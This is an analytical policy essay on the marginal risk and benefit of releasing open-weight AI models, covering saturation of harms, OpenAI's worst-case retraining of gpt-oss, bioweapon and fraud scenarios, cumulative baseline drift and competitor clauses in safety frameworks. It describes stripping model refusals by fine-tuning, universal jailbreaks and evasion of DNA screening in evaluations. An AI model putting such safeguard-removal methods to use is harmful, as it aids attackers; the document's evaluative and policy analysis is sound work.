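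Restrictions also tend to disappear as people modify models. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of fine-tuned versions listed a different licence from their parent's, usually one with fewer restrictions. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids using the model to produce pornography. When developers of derivatives replaced it, they most often chose the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which has such a rule. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident.

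Harmful follow-on work may need less variety than useful work. Many attackers can share one model that has no safeguards, while hospitals, translators and engineers often need versions adapted to their own fields. If so, the benefits of follow-on work would shrink more slowly than the harms. This is uncertain because attackers also specialise and nobody has measured the two rates.

Models that make different mistakes can help both attackers and defenders. Suppose ten models each have an independent 10% chance of finding a particular software flaw. Someone who tries all ten has a 65% chance of finding it, and an eleventh such model raises that chance to 69%. The gain is the same for a criminal who wants to exploit the flaw and a company that wants to fix it.

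Protection against shared failure is more likely to be a benefit without a matching harm. When many applications use one base model, a flaw in that model can affect them all. Tse and colleagues note that a fix for an open model reaches only the applications whose developers choose to install it. If half of the applications switched to a model without the flaw, an attack that relied on it would reach half as many. The switch would help attackers only if the new model were also more useful for attacks.

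To claim this benefit for a release, a developer would need to show that the new model's weaknesses differ from those of Qwen and other popular models, and that people who use those models now have a reason to switch. The developer could test for shared weaknesses before publishing the weights by running known attacks and difficult questions on both the new model and the most popular existing ones.

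## Whether risks level off once a capable model is open

An attacker who already has a good enough model gains little from a second one like it. This is the main reason to expect saturation, where further releases of similar capability add almost nothing to a risk.

The argument best fits threshold harms, which depend mostly on whether an attacker can do something at all, such as make a biological weapon. Suppose, with invented figures, that amateurs need a model with a harmful capability of 60 to have a realistic chance of success, and that the expected harm is 200 units a year once they have such a model.

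| Open model, in order of release | Harmful capability | Expected harm a year after release | Added by this release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 62 | 200 | 200 |
| C | 62 | 200 | 0 |
| D | 61 | 200 | 0 |

Releasing C and D added no risk, but expected harm stays at 200 units a year after B's release, however many models follow. Saturation means that the harm has stopped growing, but it can stop at a level nobody would have accepted in advance.

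In practice, the threshold at which a model becomes dangerous depends on the user, since a trained virologist needs less help than an amateur. Risk therefore rises gradually as models improve and more people become able to do harm. Releasing another equally capable model still adds no risk if everyone who would misuse it can already use the old one.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

A developer can use this argument only if it knows that its model is no more dangerous than existing ones, even after an attacker retrains it. OpenAI tried to find this out before it released gpt-oss in August 2025.

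Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build an equally good model from scratch. They retrained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing harmful requests, which cut refusals to almost zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained it to do as well as possible in cybersecurity and, with the help of web browsing, in biology. OpenAI kept these versions private.

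They compared the results with those of three open models and o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-find laboratory knowledge | About level | About level with Kimi K2 |
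| Errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About level on average | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 |

The retrained model was therefore slightly ahead of the open models overall. The version OpenAI released was closer to them, and on most tests at least one existing open model matched it or came near. The comparison probably exaggerates the retrained model's lead, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open models in the same way.

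Open models also improved during the study. SecureBio compared gpt-oss only with DeepSeek R1, the best open model it could get at the time. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that both could compete with the retrained gpt-oss. The estimated marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss therefore fell during testing, although the model had not become safer.

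These comparisons don't show how close open models were to a dangerous threshold. Comparisons with human experts gave mixed results. Every model outscored at least four in five PhD-level experts on hard-to-find laboratory knowledge, but no model matched the median expert at explaining what had gone wrong in published lab procedures.

In cybersecurity, gpt-oss's gains from retraining were within the margin of error on professional-level hacking challenges, and it still scored below o3. Without hints, no model completed an attack on any of five simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay hidden probably could not.

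Releasing gpt-oss added little biological risk because other open models could already do about as much. It also added little cybersecurity risk, but only because it could do very little in that area. The cybersecurity result is therefore not evidence that risks level off, since a better model could still have added a great deal of risk.

### How open models have moved on

Better models soon followed. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it set a new record for open models and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. It scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Cyber risk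 had therefore not levelled off by then, since an open model that closed this gap could add considerable risk. GLM-5.3 came out the next month.

In biology, open models' scores are closer together, at least on tests of knowledge. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) introduces the company's first open-weight model, Beam, and compares it with 12 others, including the larger gpt-oss model. On a SecureBio test of practical knowledge of dangerous human pathogens, all 13 scored between 48% and 61%. The median human expert scored below 31%, even on questions chosen to suit their field.

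Models with similar knowledge can still differ in what they accomplish. Beam narrowly came first on the pathogen knowledge test but eleventh on a longer task that involved getting around DNA suppliers' safety checks. It averaged 27.9% on that task, compared with 46.2% for Kimi K3, although the two models scored about the same on the knowledge test.

High test scores also don't mean that an amateur could use a model to make a weapon. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan how to make a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, mostly because one Kimi user scored 56. The sample is too small to rank the two models, and nobody did any laboratory work. But the many zeros suggest that open models with expert-level test scores were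 not yet enough for most amateurs to plan such a virus in five hours.

Reflection concluded that Beam's added biological risk was "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline" and rated the risk Limited. To receive that rating, a model must not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. Model C in the invented example would therefore qualify, even though it is as dangerous as Model B.

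This becomes a bigger problem when every developer uses the others' models as a baseline. By 2026 gpt-oss had itself become a baseline. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that a coding model from Meta was at or below the level of gpt-oss and two other open models in chemistry and biology. If all the models in such a comparison have crossed the threshold, the result will still look reassuring. Wallace and colleagues therefore urge developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well.

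### Greenblatt's estimate for biological weapons

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt estimates that harm from open models that help amateurs make biological weapons might level off at about 100,000 extra deaths a year. The estimate rests mainly on a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and Greenblatt thinks these models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points.

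An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33 points or some chance of a much worse pandemic. The expected death toll depends heavily on how many fairly competent people want to commit such an attack, and one widely reported attack could inspire others.

Greenblatt weighs these deaths against a lower chance of an AI takeover, since open models support outside safety research and raise public awareness. Researchers can retrain an open model however they like and study a version that never refuses. Greenblatt puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30% and expects takeover and other AI-related causes to kill perhaps 20% of people, or about 1.6 billion.

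On those figures, open models would have to lower expected deaths from AI by only one part in 16,000 to offset a year's 100,000 deaths. This helps explain why Greenblatt can accept so many deaths. It also makes the conclusion fragile, because nobody can measure so small an effect, and open models could instead raise expected deaths. They also help outsiders make AI more powerful, which Greenblatt thinks is probably bad.

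A second, equally capable model would change all these quantities much less. Would-be terrorists would already have a model that could help them. Researchers could already retrain and examine the first model, though a second would let them check whether a finding holds beyond the first. People who had ignored the first model would probably ignore the second.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the first model causes 100,000 deaths a year and has benefits equivalent to saving 150,000 lives a year. The second model causes 1% as many deaths, or 1,000. If it provides 5% of the first model's benefits, it saves 7,500 lives and is worth releasing. If it provides only 0.5%, it saves 750 lives and is not worth releasing. The research benefit may well shrink more slowly than the deaths, because researchers can learn from repeating an experiment on a different model, but a terrorist gains little from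 a second model with the same capabilities.

That assumes the two models are equally dangerous. Greenblatt guesses that filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third. If the first developer had done this, expected deaths would be between 33,000 and 50,000 a year, and an otherwise equal model without the filtering could bring them back to 100,000. Mild filtering may not achieve this much. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biology data in gpt-oss's training, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear loss of biological ability compared with a similar model.

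Greenblatt also assumes that closed models have good safeguards. If terrorists could get the same help from a closed model, even the first open model would cause fewer extra deaths. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports mixed evidence on such safeguards. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the safety non-profit SaferAI could not finish a cyber test on it. But in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards on many subjects. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it unclear how much more risk open models pose than closed ones.

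### Harms that grow with volume

The argument that risks level off is weaker for volume harms, which add up over many separate acts. A single engineered pandemic could kill millions, whereas a fraudster usually has to deceive many people one at a time. The total damage from volume harms therefore depends on how many attempts are worth making, which depends on what each attempt costs.

Suppose a fraudster can use a model to talk to three groups of people. The fraudster expects to take an average of 20 cents per person from a group of 1 million, 5 cents from a group of 10 million, and 1 cent from a group of 100 million. A group is worth targeting only if the expected takings per person exceed the cost of a conversation.

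| Cost per conversation | People worth targeting | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 1 million | $200,000 |
| 2 cents | 11 million | $700,000 |
| 0.5 cents | 111 million | $1.7 million |

The model is equally convincing in every row, but losses grow more than eightfold as it gets cheaper. Real price differences can be larger than those in the table. AISI looked at cyber tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, and calculated that at the developers' advertised prices they cost $12.50 each with Claude and $0.28 each with DeepSeek.

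A duplicate of an existing open model at the same price would add almost nothing, because a fraudster can already run as many copies of the old model as they can pay for. But harms that grow with the volume of use, such as fraud, keep rising when new models are cheaper or easier to use, even if they are no more capable.

Lower hardware requirements have a similar effect. DeepSeek R1 is the same size as DeepSeek-V3, which needed at least eight data-centre GPUs, while the larger gpt-oss model needs only one. OpenAI's comparison of test scores did not account for this difference. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated marginal risk as depending only on scores, and that how easy a model is to run or retrain could also matter.

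Hardware costs probably matter less to a terrorist group, which can rent eight GPUs for the short time it needs them, than to someone who makes abusive images at home. If a new image generator runs on an ordinary laptop, many more people can misuse it, even if its pictures are no more realistic than those of older models.

Weak safeguards also allow more attackers to use a model, but most existing open models already have weak safeguards, so another permissive model would add little risk. When Reflection AI tested the 13 models on high-risk biology requests, Muse Glimmer refused 77% of them, Beam 65% and gpt-oss 61%. None of the others refused more than 36%.

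Volume can also make harmful content harder to detect. A closed service can put hidden marks in the text and images it produces to help platforms recognise them. Tse and colleagues point out that people who run an open model themselves can leave these marks out and produce large amounts of fake images or phishing messages that are hard to trace. The first good open model without reliable marks adds most of this risk, and later models add more if they make the content cheaper to produce.

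### When a tolerable activity becomes disastrous

An activity that is worthwhile on a small scale can be disastrous on a large one, so society can accept a few thousand biology students without having to accept an open model that teaches the same things. People sometimes defend open models by arguing otherwise, pointing out that biology teachers and textbooks also spread dangerous knowledge.

Suppose that each person who learns some biology does 1 unit of good, but also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The catastrophe costs 5,000 units and wipes out everyone's good work. With n people:

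expected value = n × 0.9999ⁿ − 5,000 × (1 − 0.9999ⁿ)

Here 0.9999ⁿ is the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe.

| People | Chance of a catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | +49 |
| 1,000 | 10% | +429 |
| 10,000 | 63% | +518 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% | −4,995 |

The people in the last row are no more dangerous individually than those in the first, but there are more of them. The benefits grow with the number of people until a catastrophe becomes so likely that it outweighs them. Real students may also be less dangerous than those in the table, because a long course discourages impulsive people and gives teachers a chance to notice a threat.

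The example is a good reply to the comparison with textbooks, but it is a weak argument against releasing a duplicate model, which gives hardly any new people access to dangerous abilities. It is a stronger argument against a release that makes a dangerous ability available to a much larger group. By the last row, the harm has levelled off because a catastrophe is already almost certain, and doubling the number of people can hardly make it more likely.

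### How far defenders can catch up

In the examples so far, defences stay fixed. In practice defenders adapt, so the harm from a given model may fall over time. For example, a software company can use an open model to find and fix flaws in its own code. A criminal who later runs the same model on that code will find fewer flaws.

Defenders can also start preparing before an open model comes out. Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, and AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models, before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

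Experts disagree about whether defenders can move fast enough. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated. He thinks a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week while a hospital cannot, The Next Web reports. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that an attacker needs only one success, while defenders have to cover every weakness. Zhang also cites an early poll of experts that suggests attackers may have the advantage in the short term.

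In biology, the most promising defence is to check orders for synthetic DNA and the people who place them. Greenblatt thinks much better checks could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, though not from later models that can help design new weapons. Such checks would reduce the harm from every open model, including those already released. A second, equally capable model would still add little harm, but total harm would level off much lower.

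### Which harms are likely to level off

Risks most plausibly level off for biological weapons and other attacks in which one success can do enormous damage and the model is a small part of the cost. Even then, the new and older models must be equally good at the dangerous task after retraining, and would-be attackers must be able to use the older one. Cyberattacks are a mixed case. A second model with the same skills adds little for a gang that wants to break into one bank, but if it is cheaper, it helps a gang that attacks thousands of small firms. The best open models are still improving quickly.

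| Harm | When an equally capable model could still add risk | Is saturation plausible? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Older models lack dangerous knowledge that the new one has | Yes, possibly at a very high level of harm |
| Targeted cyberattacks | The new model is easier to run unaided | At a fixed level of skill, but open models are still improving |
| Mass cyberattacks and fraud | The new model is cheaper or faster | Only once cost no longer limits attackers |
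| Abusive images | The new model runs on ordinary devices or needs less skill | Only once almost anyone can already make them |

OpenAI's gpt-oss study covered only biology and cybersecurity, and measured capability rather than cost or ease of use. Its results are much stronger evidence of little added risk for the first row of the table than for the last two.

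## How many small steps add up

Reflection AI compared Beam with existing open models. Beam is now part of that open baseline, so the next developer can compare its own model with Beam. Each release moves the baseline a little, and many releases together can move it far.

Suppose a regulator investigates a new open model only if it is more than 5% more capable than the best existing one. Twelve developers then release models in turn, each 4% more capable than the last. None of the releases triggers an investigation, but the twelfth model is about 60% more capable than the best model available before the first release (1.04¹² ≈ 1.60).

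Steps of this size are enough to produce fast progress. Open models have stayed a fairly steady distance behind closed ones, so the length of task they can complete must be doubling about as fast as it is for closed models, which is every 5.5 months by Mozilla's estimate. If developers released ten successive record-breaking open models in that time, each would need to improve on the last by only about 7%.

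The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* calls the build-up of small increases in risk the "boiling frog" problem. It proposes that companies or regulators first decide how much total risk they can tolerate, keep that threshold stable, and then check whether the next small increase would cross it. Better defences could also keep the added risk low as models improve.

### Adding up harms and benefits

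The same sum applies to benefits. In the earlier worked example, harm was h²/50 and good was 2u, and existing open models had a harmful capability of 50 and a useful capability of 60. If each of the twelve releases raises both capabilities by 4%, the totals are:

| Releases so far | Harmful capability | Useful capability | Total harm added | Total good added | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0 | 62.4 | 4.1 | 4.8 | +0.7 |
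| 5 | 60.8 | 73.0 | 24 | 26 | +2 |
| 12 | 80.1 | 96.1 | 78 | 72 | −6 |

Together, the releases add 72 units of good, even though none adds more than 8 and a critic could call each one redundant. A clinic's staff might not notice the difference between one translation model and the next, but they would notice the difference between the first and the twelfth.

Comparing each release with the last one hides the totals only when somebody treats a small number as zero. The twelve marginal risks add up to exactly 78 units, and the twelve marginal benefits to exactly 72. In this example, a developer who carefully weighed harm against good, such as 4.1 units against 4.8, would approve the first five releases and stop at the sixth, because from then on each release does more harm than good.

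Being that careful is hard in practice. If a test has a margin of error of 5%, a 4% improvement will usually look like no difference, and twelve honest reports in a row could each show no clear increase in risk.

### Two laboratories in the same week

Adding up the marginal effects of each release gives the right total when releases come one after another, but not when they come together. Suppose no capable open model exists, and that one such model would add 100 units of harm and 150 of good. Two laboratories then publish equally capable models in the same week. However accurately each laboratory measures, it will find that its own model adds nothing given the other's release, even though the two releases together add 100 units of harm and 150 of good.

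In the summer of 2025, gpt-oss, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 performed about equally well on some biology tests. If any one of them had not been released, attackers would still have had the other two.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed cases like this in chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one, two people shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either shot would have been fatal. Neither shooter makes a difference, because the victim would have died anyway. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither had acted wrongly. An act that harms nobody on its own can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, and an act that benefits nobody on its own can likewise be the right thing to do because the set it belongs to benefits people.

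This principle needs a limit, or bystanders would be to blame too. Parfit counted only the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If a third laboratory had published a much weaker model that week, it would not belong to the group, because withholding its model would have made no difference even if the other two had withheld theirs.

Some courts reason in a similar way. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. Each company can truthfully claim that its own precautions would not have saved the worker. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable.

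To divide a joint result among several contributors, economists often use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. It imagines the contributors acting in every possible order, records what each one adds, and takes the average. For the harm from the two laboratories:

| Order of release | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 100 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 100 |
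| Average | 50 | 50 |

The shares of the harm now add up to the full 100 units. Each laboratory also gets credit for 75 of the 150 units of good, so it can't accept that credit without also accepting its share of the harm.

The method also works when the models differ. If A's model alone would cause 100 units of harm and B's alone would cause 120, A's share is 50 and B's is 70. Attackers might also do more damage by combining two models with different strengths than by using either alone. Williams and colleagues think such combinations probably help attackers at least sometimes. If each model alone would cause 100 units of harm and the pair would cause 130, each laboratory's share rises from 50 to 65.

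### Stopping because others will continue

A developer might reason that it can stop publishing weights because others will provide the same benefits anyway. Its credit under the Shapley value is a poor guide to what it should do, even though giving up credit for 75 units of good seems like a reason to keep publishing.

Parfit used a story about a hundred trapped miners to show that dividing credit equally can mislead people about where they would do the most good. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift and save all the miners. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself while a fifth person takes your place on the platform. Leaving is better because 110 people survive instead of 100, even though your equal share of the miners' rescue would be 25 lives. Similarly, a developer whose model would duplicate someone else's may do more good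 by spending the money on a model for a neglected language.

The argument that one more release adds little depends on another laboratory actually publishing a similar model. Suppose two laboratories could each release one, and the public gains 150 units of good if at least one does. Each laboratory gives up the equivalent of 10 units to prepare a release, and each is 95% sure the other will publish. Each then expects its own release to add only 5% of 150, or 7.5 units. Since that is less than 10, both hold back and the public loses all 150 units.

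That mistake is fairly easy to correct. If B still hasn't published after a few weeks, A can go ahead, and the public has lost only those weeks. But if both laboratories publish a dangerous model because each wrongly expects the other to do so, neither can take it back. Developers should therefore want better evidence of what their rivals will do to justify a release than to justify waiting.

Sometimes no single developer can improve matters. If the two models together would cause 200 units of harm and 150 of good, the world would be better off with neither, but a developer that holds back while the other publishes prevents none of the harm. Only an agreement or a law that covers both would help. The Shapley value is more useful here because it gives each developer a net share of −25 units, which shows that both have a reason to support such an agreement.

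### Whether small harms give a warning

Small steps also have the advantage that people may notice the harm while it is still small. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in August 2026 that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective. That might mean an anthrax attack that kills two people instead of one. Alexander expects governments to panic at that point and ban open weights. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but readily reacts to them, so campaigners should push for early action only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

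The argument is convincing for hacking. Criminals already hack hundreds of people every day, so a rise in attacks would show up quickly, and the early damage would be costly but limited. If developers instead held back twelve small improvements and released them all at once, defenders would face the same total increase with no time to adjust.

Rare attacks are a harder case. Alexander gives the strongest objection himself: bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If effectiveness doubles every four months, that leaves three years for a warning to arrive. If it doubles every month, it leaves nine months. Assuming that attempts happen at random:

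chance of no attempt = e^(−attempts per year × years)

| Attempts per year | Chance of no attempt in three years | Chance of no attempt in nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 86% |

These rates are invented, but they show how much the argument depends on speed. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. That helps his argument, though perhaps not enough, because even if AI quadrupled the lower rate to 0.8 attempts a year, there would still be a 55% chance of no attempt in nine months. He also expects hacking alone to alarm governments into acting, which is plausible, but their rules might cover only hacking.

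Greenblatt's estimate for biological weapons raises the same problem. If the 100,000 extra deaths a year came from a rise of 0.33 percentage points in the yearly chance of a pandemic, there would be only about a 3% chance of an extra pandemic in ten years. People could conclude after a decade without a disaster that open models were safe, even though the expected death toll was a million. Failed attacks and arrests might reveal the danger sooner, but only if investigators learned that an AI model had helped. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes how hard it is to track what people do with open models, so investigators may not find out.

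A warning is also less useful when nobody can undo the earlier steps. If the seventh of twelve releases leads to an attack and governments then ban further releases, attackers still have the seventh. They may also have the eighth and ninth if those came out during the investigation. Waiting for a warning is therefore reasonable only if people can tolerate the harm that open models can do by then indefinitely, or if defenders can reduce it later.

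### Fixing the baseline

A regulator could keep the baseline fixed by comparing every new model with the world at a set date. It could instead limit how much harmful capability developers add over a period, or set an absolute ceiling on what an open model may be able to do. These rules give different results for the twelve releases, which start from a harmful capability of 50.

| Rule | Releases that pass |
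|---|---|
| No step above 5% | All twelve |
| No more than 10% in any calendar year | Two a year, so all twelve within six years |
| No more than 20% above the starting model | Four |
| Harmful capability no higher than 60 | Four |

The annual limit only slows the process down, because it starts again from a higher level each January. That may still be worthwhile if defenders use the extra years well. A limit shared by all developers would reward whoever used it up first, while separate limits would let twelve developers take one step each.

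Comparing models against a fixed date shows the total effect of many releases, but a developer can learn little from it about the effect of one more. Compared with 2021, a new model identical to Kimi K3.1 Pro would seem to add enormous risk, even though attackers could already download its equal. Its benefit would seem just as large, since the clinic had nothing like it in 2021 either.

The ceiling and the fixed date produce the same result in the table only because 60 happens to be 20% above 50. Unlike the fixed date, the ceiling lets developers make models more useful as long as harmful capability stays below the limit. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes a related approach, with tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and context instead of precedent. Tse and colleagues would suspend any release that crosses certain "red lines", and would have developers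 regularly review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. They also argue that the right threshold depends on how well society can absorb harm, so a ceiling could rise because screening of DNA orders has improved, for example, but should not rise just because somebody has broken it.

European transport regulation has a stricter rule. As Williams and colleagues explain, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the baseline still moves, but only towards greater safety. AI developers could not easily adopt the same rule, because a model that gets better at coding usually gets better at cyberattacks too.

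In biology, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures a model's help to novices against the "tools available in 2021". Once a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it, and the framework treats publishing weights as a change that can require a new assessment. The retrained gpt-oss stayed below High, so the release passed a fixed test as well as a comparison with other open models. Mowshowitz's worry that the process could repeat is fair about the comparison, but the High threshold should end the repetition once a model reaches it.

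### Clauses about other developers' models

A ceiling on risk is hardest to keep once another developer has exceeded it. If a dangerous open model is already available and the risk has reached saturation, a developer that holds back a similar model gives up the benefits and prevents little harm. Several companies have clauses for this situation. Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

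| Framework | Operative words | What the comparison affects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" | Safeguards, if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Anthropic, May 2025, since replaced | "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Safeguards, if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
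| Meta, February 2025 | "would not occur without this particular model" | Whether a model counts as a critical risk at all |

OpenAI's clause requires that the change not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, that OpenAI announce it publicly, and that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. If the other model is open and people can strip its safeguards, almost any protection on a closed service would meet the last requirement. That requirement would be harder to meet if OpenAI published its own weights, because people could strip those safeguards too. The clause is therefore more useful for relaxing safeguards on a closed service than for justifying an open release.

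The clause may not last in its current form. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, announced that the company would revise the framework. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity.

Joint causation is a problem for Meta's wording. If two developers publish equally dangerous models in the same week, the threat would still occur if either model were withheld, so neither is critical on a literal reading. A third and a fourth would also pass. Parfit's test would include both of the first two, because the threat would not have occurred if both developers had withheld their models. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies its test in practice.

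Amazon, which published Ergo, has a less explicit version. Under its February 2025 framework, it assesses whether a model gives attackers material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools". Williams and colleagues think that phrase might cover other companies' models. If it does, the threshold for Ergo's successor will depend on what Moonshot AI and Z.ai have released by then.

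Anthropic's 2025 policy justified lower safeguards on the grounds that the company would add little to the risk. It also committed Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now aims to publish regular reports on overall risk, including cases where a model is dangerous but adds little to what competitors have already released. Such reports make it harder to overlook how far the baseline has moved, though they can't stop it from moving.

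Williams and colleagues warn that clauses of this kind let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. One company's lower safeguards can give the next company a reason to lower its own. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI similarly worried in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

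To use such a clause honestly, a company has to show that the rival model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards to match would not raise the total risk. The first two are easier to show when the rival model is open, because anyone can download and test it. The third is still difficult, because attackers may not know about the rival model or may find it hard to switch to. Accidents such as bad medical advice also become more common as more people use poorly protected models, whichever company makes them.

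The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow a comparison with open models under Commitment 6, which covers security measures. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether companies can use the same comparison to relax safety measures, which come under Commitment 5. The difference matters for open weights because security measures protect a model's weights from theft, which is no longer a concern once the developer publishes them. Permission to relax those measures therefore isn't evidence that publishing is safe.

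## Releases slightly better than the best open model

The clauses about other developers' models don't help a developer whose model is slightly better than every open model, because the developer can't point to an equal one. The developer can still argue that a small improvement adds little. But a model often has to reach a certain standard before anyone can do much with it, and a small improvement may be enough to reach that standard.

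### Small steps and thresholds

As in the earlier invented example, suppose an open model adds 200 units of harm a year once its harmful capability reaches 60. Suppose also that small firms can't trust a model with a whole job until its useful capability reaches 70, and that reaching 70 adds 300 units of good a year. The best open model has a harmful capability of 58 and a useful capability of 68.

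| New model crosses | Harmful capability | Useful capability | Marginal risk | Marginal benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither threshold | 59 | 69 | 0 | 0 |
| Usefulness only | 59 | 71 | 0 | 300 |
| Harm only | 61 | 69 | 200 | 0 |
| Both | 61 | 71 | 200 | 300 |

All four models are one to three points ahead of the best open model, but the symmetry argument is right only about the one that crosses neither threshold. When a model crosses both thresholds, its risk and benefit rise together, as the argument predicts, but neither is small.

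A slightly better translation model would probably cross neither threshold, since existing models already translate the clinic's leaflets and the fraudster's emails well enough. GLM-5.2 plausibly crossed only the usefulness threshold. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* predicted an "explosion in usage" once open models could match Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, and judged that GLM-5.2 had reached that level in June 2026. GLM-5.2 also helped with simpler cyberattacks, but in later tests it never carried out the most severe kind.

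A model would cross only the harm threshold if it matched existing ones at everyday work but was the first to include virology information that other developers had filtered out. A few biologists would benefit, but most users would notice no difference. GLM-5.3 seems to have crossed both thresholds, at least in cybersecurity.

Users have different capability thresholds, so harms and benefits rise over a range of capability, but small improvements within that range still matter much more than small improvements elsewhere.

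### How large a step GLM-5.3 was

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for about two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company wanted time to test and strengthen its safeguards, and that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments in the meantime.

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its gains came from further training. Z.ai had the model practise finding software flaws, but its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that cyber ability grew "faster than we expected". According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), Z.ai did not intend the model to become so much better at building attacks.

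Kimi K3 was the leading open model when GLM-5.3 appeared. The first row below comes from Artificial Analysis's general index as of August, and Z.ai reported the other figures.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index | 53 | 60 | 60 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computing tasks) | 81.0 | 88.3 | 88.2 |
| AutomationBench (office tasks) | 26.2 | 46.7 | 48.2 |
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 |
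| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym (attacks built in two hours, out of 869) | 29 | 36 | 105 |

GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 at almost everything, so its gain in general ability over that model was not small. Compared with Kimi K3, it had about the same general ability but was far better at building attacks. Kimi K3 is the better comparison for marginal risk and benefit because anyone could already download it. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* likewise described progress in "a narrower set of capabilities".

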